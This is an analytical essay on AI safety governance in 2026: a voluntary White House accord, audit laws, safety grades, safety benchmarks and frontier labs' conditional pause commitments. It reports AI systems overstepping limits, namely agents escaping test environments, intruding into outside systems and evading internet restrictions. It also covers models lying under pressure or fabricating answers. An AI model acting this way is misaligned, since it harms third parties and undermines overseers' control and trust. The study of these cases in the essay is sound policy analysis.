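The order's effect on developers is hard to check because the government kept the details of the review process confidential. In September, a coalition of campaigners asked Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

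### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories accepted four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
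2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Gan adds that it has no penalties. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so an auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended while the company trains its next model as fast as it can.

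Companies can also choose who audits them, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose work was spot-checked. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The signatories could copy this arrangement without changing the accord's four layers. But the accord relies on each board to act on a bad report, whereas regulators in Gujarat could punish the factory.

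CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, to hire an outside auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Even if every company keeps these promises on time, the accord may not deserve all the credit, since Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed it. Meta would be a better test of the accord's effect, because Zuckerberg had argued that companies could look after safety by themselves.

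### Audit laws and European powers

The accord's signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually turn its steps into law. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors, and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Most of these companies had already published frameworks, so the existence of the documents is little evidence of the law's effect. In March the White House (2026) proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, which gives developers some reason to wait before investing much in compliance.

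Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have software that helps them choose whom to hire or promote checked for bias every year, and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues had students look for the summaries of 391 employers and found only 18. The other employers may not all have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially affects the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. When a law lets companies decide whether they need an audit, outsiders may be unable to tell which companies are exempt and which are breaking the law.

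The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.8 billion. These powers are too new for anyone to know how much they change what developers do.

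An older case shows that losing access to a market can lead a company to change its product quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. But these changes were easy to make and didn't require OpenAI to delay a more capable model.

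Companies can also respond to regulation by withholding products from a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming image-capable Llama model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. European customers went without the model, but Meta kept developing it. A rule that applies in only one market puts little pressure on a company to slow AI development if the company can earn enough elsewhere.

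### Purchasing

Contracts have had clearer consequences so far than any other government instrument, but they have not favoured caution. In the same January memorandum, Hegseth gave the Department of War 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He also told it to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A developer that forbids some military uses on safety grounds can't accept these terms unchanged.

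By banning Anthropic's technology, the Pentagon showed that it will give up a leading supplier over a disagreement about safety. The ban is not evidence that the threat of one makes developers comply, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite it. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would find it harder to refuse the department's demands.

The department could use the same purchasing power to reward care, for instance by starting its 30-day clock only after an outside evaluator had finished testing a model. A developer that wanted the contract would then have a reason to give evaluators early access, and a rival that released its model untested would gain no advantage with the department.

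## Do public safety grades change what companies do?

Customers such as the Department of War could reward careful developers only if they knew which developers were more careful. Outside bodies publish safety grades, which rate companies on their safety or transparency practices, partly to provide this information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), competition may reward profits over safety, and making companies' practices comparable should create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

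A safety grade, like a capability score, matters only if somebody acts on it. Customers can move their contracts, recruits can turn down job offers, investors can demand a higher return, and lawmakers can make a grading criterion a legal requirement. Amodei's race to the top depends mainly on recruits and customers.

Even a small increase in revenue from a better safety grade could pay for some safety work. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If a better grade raised that by 0.1%, the company would gain $67 million, enough to pay 165 staff software engineers at the top of its salary range. But if earning the grade also delayed a model launch by a month, and the delay cost 1% of the year's revenue, the company would lose ten times what it gained. Grades should therefore more easily change what a company publishes or whom it hires than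 when it releases a model.

### The ratings and their scores

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since December 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts read evidence on each company and gave it letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The evidence covered 37 indicators and came from public documents and an optional company survey. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American university scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a C 2.

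| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 in July 2026 was 0.02 below a C+. If the overall score is a simple average across reviewers and areas, OpenAI would have kept its C+ with a grade one step higher from one reviewer in three areas. The institute has also changed some of its reviewers and its indicators. The first edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

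Companies that answer the survey also do better. Five answered it for the December 2025 edition, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented this as a win for transparency. NDTV reported that in July 2026 Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. Alibaba got a D- and the other three failed, while the remaining five companies got grades from D- to C+. The survey gives companies credit for work that outsiders can't see, but companies with little to report may also be less likely to answer it.

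Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures something narrower, which is how much developers disclose. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on.) Its researchers ask 100 questions about each company, such as whether it reveals the size of its training data, and award a point for each sufficient answer. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compared the third edition with the two before it. These are the scores of the companies in all three, with the average for every company scored that year:

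| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| All companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 all 14 companies wrote reports for the index and could add facts they had never published. Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025. The researchers prepared the other six, which scored about half as much as the companies' own. The researchers also made the questions harder, keeping only 9 of the 100 unchanged and writing 55 new ones. New companies lowered the average too, since the six companies in the table fell by 11 points between 2024 and 2025 while the overall average fell by 17.

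Harder questions can't explain why some companies' scores rose while others fell. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. Each company wrote its own report in both years. Meta and OpenAI were the most open of the six companies in 2023 and the least open two years later.

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 and did most of the work himself. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* explains that he listed actions AI developers should take to improve safety, then evaluated the developers against the list. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how companies changed. In the second version, he weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how much it revealed about a company. Anthropic got 70% for publishing and supporting safety research, and xAI got 0%. No company got more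 than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers.

Stein-Perlman called these scores "largely judgment calls" and endorsed his words more than his numbers, although he defended the numbers as much better than nothing in a discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. When he sent companies questions in April 2024, he got almost no replies (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Questions for labs*). One employee gave a limited answer in a personal capacity. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. His notice gives no reason, so it isn't evidence that the project failed, but scores that are no longer updated can't put much pressure on companies.

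### What changed after the grades

The Transparency Index offers the clearest evidence that a rating changed what companies did. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. They did so in reports written for the index, so a law or a scandal is an unlikely explanation. In 2025, the index's researchers showed each company its provisional scores, and companies then clarified or corrected an average of 19 answers, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points.

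Some of the new information concerned safety. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, though the two groups of companies were not the same. Wan and colleagues say their index prompted some of these disclosures.

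A company can describe its security without improving it, and it can also stop disclosing information it used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the most open companies in the index.

Evidence that grades have changed how companies handle risk is much weaker. Meta published its first framework for managing the risks of frontier models in February 2025, two months after the AI Safety Index gave it an F. But Meta had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the index existed, to publish the framework by February 2025. The grade can't be the reason Meta made that promise, though it may have affected how much effort Meta put into the document.

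Laws will make later improvements harder to attribute to the grades. When the index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy, according to Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*. California's frontier AI law has since required the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, so a company that improves its policy now may only be obeying the law. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, and Wan and colleagues trace this to the European Union's code of practice, which lists the same risk.

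Several company practices got worse while outsiders were grading them. The four companies with the highest grades in the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. This received prominent press coverage, including Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same four also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. The reviewers criticised both changes, but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, so a customer who read only that grade would not have known about either.

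Commercial and legal pressures probably explain part of the decline in transparency. Companies that face copyright lawsuits have good reason not to list their training data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Details about chips and computing power may also help competitors. But Wan and colleagues point out that nearly every company faces these pressures, while scores for disclosing how models are built ranged from zero at Mistral to full marks at IBM. They attribute most of the variation to how much each company cares about being open.

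Customers may influence how much a company cares about openness. Three of the four developers that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places, and IBM advertises its models' security and governance to corporate buyers. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more use for information about the model than an individual chatbot user does. The fourth developer, Amazon, scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

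The best-known American developers gain much less from a high score. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, publicity can raise the worst performers to the level of their rivals, but no higher.

Even companies with the worst grades can reject them. Mistral told AFP that the AI Safety Index did not suit its approach of releasing open models. The objection has some merit, since a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But Mistral also fell from 55 to 18 on the Transparency Index, which reviewed a model the company had kept closed.

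### Restaurants, hospitals and cars

Other industries have published grades for decades, and researchers have compared places with and without them. In January 1998, for example, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card to display in the window, with an A for a hygiene score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared restaurants before and after the change, and used the rest of California as a control when measuring illness. Inspection scores went up. Revenue rose by almost 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, which Jin and Leslie took as evidence that kitchens had really become cleaner.

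This became a standard example of disclosure working, but the health result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the cards arrived, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading had an equally large drop. The higher inspection scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because inspectors can be generous to a restaurant that is just short of an A. Customers do seem to have cared about the cards, but it is no longer clear that the cards reduced illness.

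Heart surgery shows how a grade can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass patients, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see. A surgeon could therefore improve a score by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

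David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) looked for both responses in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing the two states with the rest of the country. They followed everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so the larger group includes the patients they turned away. After the report cards appeared, the patients who got surgery were about 4 to 5% less ill, as measured by their earlier hospital spending. Patients and hospitals were also better matched, with more of the sickest going to teaching hospitals. But overall, treatment cost more and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

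By New York's own figures, the adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But hospitals had also begun to record more risk factors, which lowers the adjusted rate even when the actual death rate stays the same. The share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years, and the true share is very unlikely to have risen that fast.

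Report cards did improve some surgeons' work. Jonathan Kolstad (2013) studied report cards in Pennsylvania and found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their colleagues as they did to losing business. A grade may therefore influence professionals who take pride in their work even when customers ignore it, and AI companies employ many people who say they joined because of safety.

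With cars, the link between grade and quality is much stronger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them from "good" to "poor". In a study of real accidents, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund (2011) found that drivers of cars rated good for side impacts were about 70% less likely to die when another vehicle hit their side of the car than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. This shows that the test predicts safety, but not that the ratings caused manufacturers to build safer cars, because regulators were also tightening side-impact rules and side airbags were spreading.

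A later test gives stronger evidence that grades cause design changes. In 2012 the institute began crash-testing the driver's-side front corner of cars, and manufacturers strengthened their designs until many cars were rated good. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned that rating, and only one did well enough to be rated good. General progress in engineering or a new crash safety law should have improved both sides. The difference between the sides is therefore strong evidence that the grade led manufacturers to improve their designs, and that they did little beyond what it measured. The institute started rating the passenger's side the next year.

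The same comparison would be useful in AI. If a rating works, companies should improve more on graded questions than on similar ungraded ones. IBM's reports for the Transparency Index fit this pattern, since almost every answer copies the layout of the researchers' examples. It is harder to think of a safety practice that companies improved because the AI Safety Index covered it, while neglecting a similar one it left out.

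The comparison with cars and hospitals also suggests how to design an AI rating. Surgeons could choose easier patients to improve their grades, whereas car makers can't choose an easier crash test or hide a weak frame by how they answer a survey. AI developers are more like the surgeons, because they choose which tests to publish, which version of a model to submit and whether to cooperate at all. They could also test their public model carefully while using a riskier one internally. Evaluators could prevent much of this by choosing the tests themselves and running them on every model a company uses.

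### Whether safety tests measure safety

Even an evaluator who chooses the tests needs ones that measure safety. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024), examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. It uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as if it were progress in safety. If scores on a safety benchmark mostly rise with capability, a developer can improve its score just by training a larger model, and rewarding that score encourages developers to advance capability faster.

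The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They took its results on a range of ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. They then calculated a weighted sum

$$c_m = \sum_b w_b z_{mb}$$

where $z_{mb}$ is the scaled result of model $m$ on benchmark $b$. A standard technique, principal component analysis, picks the weights $w_b$ that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. This one number accounted for about three quarters of all the variation, so models that were good at one ordinary test were usually good at the others.

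Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s two ranks. $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, $\rho$ is 0.9.

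TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, and so did ETHICS, a well-known test of moral judgement. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where a lower score is safer. The correlation between capability and safety on that test was nearly −0.9. The danger it measures grows with capability unless somebody works to prevent it.

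The formula used to grade safety can matter as much as the topic being graded. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation above 0.9 with capability, largely because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which covers only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.2. A company that reported the Brier score could claim a large improvement in safety after making its model better at answering questions.

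A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, since a customer may reasonably want the more truthful model, whatever made it truthful. But a grade meant to reward extra care should give little weight to improvements that developers get from scale anyway. Correlation also doesn't show whether safety work made models more capable. Training models to follow instructions improved both safety and capability, and a grader who looked only at the correlation would count that work as capability.

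Later work suggests the problem lies more in particular tests than in honesty or safety as such. Many of the same researchers published the MASK benchmark in 2025 to separate honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for instance by telling it to act as a company's spokesman. The model is dishonest if it contradicts its belief, whether or not that belief is true. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

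OpenAI's own results from April 2025 show a similar pattern. On a set of questions about public figures, its o3 model answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for the older o1, but made up answers about twice as often (33% against 16%). o3 would therefore get a higher truthfulness score than o1 if the score were based on correct answers, but a lower one if it were based on false statements.

*Safetywashing* calculated its correlations across a range of weak to strong models available by 2024. Today's leading models all score near the top of the older tests, so small differences could reorder their rankings, and the correlations might be quite different. Anyone using a safety benchmark to grade current models would have to recalculate the correlations.

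A company could raise its grade on the AI Safety Index or the Transparency Index without building a more powerful model, because neither rating simply tracks capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the Safety Index and also make many of the most capable models, perhaps because rich companies can afford more safety staff and longer reports. But xAI, which also builds frontier models, got an F, below Z.ai and Alibaba. On the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest, though none of them is near the frontier.

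## Do limits a company sets for itself hold under competition?

A self-set limit is a company's own promise to stop, delay or add safeguards when a model reaches a stated capability or fails a stated test. A safety grade, by contrast, is an outsider's opinion of what the company already does. A self-set limit is easy to promise while models are far from it, but keeping it can mean holding back a finished model while a rival releases one just as good.

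### How a limit works

Most of these promises have four parts. A test or estimate measures a dangerous capability, such as how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A threshold marks the level at which the company must act. A safeguard, such as better protection against theft, has to be ready before the company continues. Finally, somebody decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide on the advice of an internal safety group, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

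The people who judge whether a company has reached one of its limits can have considerable discretion. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less confident in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it admitted that the overall factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

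In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. If the July models had already crossed it, the announcement came nearly four months later. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In a safety report dated one day before the announcement, Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

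Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The measurement is also very rough. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's range for the recent speed-up in capabilities ran from about 1.3 to 3, so a reasonable person could have placed Anthropic above or below 2. A company with a close rival has a motive to place itself below 2, but Anthropic eventually placed itself above, nine days before its shares began trading.

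Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the measures that follow include wider monitoring of what its models do, stronger computer security and more testing. These make development more expensive, but a company can adopt all of them and keep training.

### Clauses about rivals

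Companies have accounted for competition in these policies from the start. The table compares what several versions allow a company to do in response to its rivals.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its limits, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing for regulation |
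| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Adjust its own safeguards, if this adds no meaningful risk, the public is told, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Make its own adoption depend on theirs |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (version 3.0) | Anthropic has no significant lead | Continue without pausing |

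Anthropic's 2023 clause was an exception for emergencies in which the company might need its own AI to help stop a reckless actor. Its 2024 clause and OpenAI's rest instead on the argument that once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, one more adds little to the danger. The argument is most convincing for misuse, since a criminal needs only one model without safeguards. It is less convincing for the risk that a company loses control of its own AI, because each badly controlled system adds to that risk.

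OpenAI's exception has the strictest conditions, and the company would struggle to meet them. OpenAI later wrote that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A company in that position can't honestly claim to have confirmed that a rival is less careful. But its managers may still suspect it, and they can shorten a round of testing because of that suspicion without invoking the exception.

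Google DeepMind's version is looser. The company treats some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that they do society little good unless every developer with similar models adopts them. That may be true, but if every company waits for the others, none of them will adopt the protections.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model past a threshold unless the required safeguards were ready, and to pause if they weren't. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model if the company has a significant lead, but it may continue if it doesn't have one.

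Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to keep one-sided promises while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and that one company probably couldn't achieve some of the safeguards it had promised for later models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

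A reader named Roger Dearnaley puts numbers on the main argument in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic's leaders think that AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone would then cost 20 percentage points, unless it persuaded others to stop too. If a stop by everyone would raise the chance to 90%, and Anthropic's example has a probability $q$ of bringing that about, stopping is better only if

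$$0.9q + 0.6(1-q) > 0.8, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Few people would put $q$ that high. But a rival that considers itself the careful one will make the same calculation and reach the same conclusion, so each company may keep going because it distrusts the others. The calculation also applies only to stopping for good. A company that waits six weeks is still in the race, so it risks far less than 20 points.

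Critics reply that a promise to delay only when ahead applies when delaying would hurt a company least and lapses when the company is most tempted to cut corners. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that was clearly alarming. In June, the blog Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse.

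Anthropic still makes one unconditional promise. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The promise has no test or threshold, so an outsider could never tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

The law could make self-set limits firmer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published safety framework, though Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. Zvi also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

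### The pauses of 2026

Despite the weaker promises, companies held back more in 2026 than in any earlier year. These are the main cases.

| Step | What set it off | Length | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | No incident that was public at the time | February to June | OpenAI had GPT-5.5 out by May |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training at about the same time |
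| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Models reached outside systems during tests | Several weeks | OpenAI also had training on hold |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Agents got round limits on what they could reach | No end date when announced in September | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests and its researchers' concerns | Planned for October; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November | Google and Anthropic released new models |
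| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |

The first case, Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos, gets the least attention. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay ended before 21 July, the date of the first public incident listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so it is good evidence that a company can hold back a valuable model before an accident embarrasses it. But the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and he gave it months later, when he had a reputation for caution to defend.

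From July, most of the steps came after something had gone wrong. In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic made a similar pause after four of its models left their test environments and got into other people's computer systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Suspending the tests removed a source of accidents but left Anthropic knowing less about what its models could do. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue, but gave no figure for their cost.

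OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and most use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent that had got round a limit on internet access during training, while the Associated Press connected it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", also without giving a figure. Anthropic did not wait for OpenAI and released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the agent got round the limit.

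Among the incident-era cases, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release comes closest to a limit working as intended. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Because the decision became public in the same week as the broader pause, it is hard to say whether the test results would have been enough to stop the release at a time of less pressure.

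OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by shelving the model. In November its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's record score on Epoch AI's index. The few weeks between the shelved model and its successor are short compared with the leads of several months that companies say they fear losing. The short gap also means that shelving one version did little to slow the development of later ones.

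After an incident, customers ask whether a company's products are safe, officials open inquiries, and staff threaten to leave. Under this pressure, pausing can cost less than continuing, so even managers who care only about profit might choose it. These pauses therefore show that companies can stop for several weeks and stay competitive, but they don't show that a self-imposed threshold would have stopped them if nothing had gone wrong.

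### A delay without an incident

Anthropic announced the last of these steps on 30 November. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by six weeks because it had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that the delay wasn't prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't good enough by January.

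The company took several related steps:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, improve. Some launches slipped as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
- It delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will also not use that model for research on making later models more capable.
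- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others are now following, including some senior technical leaders.
- It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports.

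The 100 people are only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but they matter more than that because they come from the teams that make models more capable. Moving them is also harder to fake than a change of date, since they know whether they have moved.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The company could also use its chips for other capability work during the delay and lose much less than six weeks of progress.

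One reason to believe the delay is real is that Anthropic had already disclosed what is almost certainly the same delay in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it wanted better protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property. In the November essay, Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. Guarding the weights protects the public from thieves who would misuse them, but it also protects Anthropic's products from being copied, so the delay partly served the company's commercial interest.

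The dates also show that no threshold forced Anthropic to delay, since it had chosen to do so by 26 October, two weeks before it decided that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It may have seen that coming, since it warned in an amended prospectus in early November that it might meet the threshold imminently. Nor did version 3.0 clearly require a delay, because Anthropic's best public model was only level with OpenAI's. Anthropic seems to have done more than its written policy required. That counts against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible, and somewhat against Zvi's conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. But its leaders chose a new standard, will judge whether they have met it, and could choose a lower one next time.

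Incidents may have contributed to the delay. Anthropic disclosed it in the same prospectus as its models' intrusions into outside systems. Those intrusions may not have caused the decision, but a summer of accidents across the industry could have persuaded Anthropic's leaders that their old standard was too low. The Mythos delay came before that summer, so it is a clearer example of a delay that no incident prompted.

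### What the delay cost

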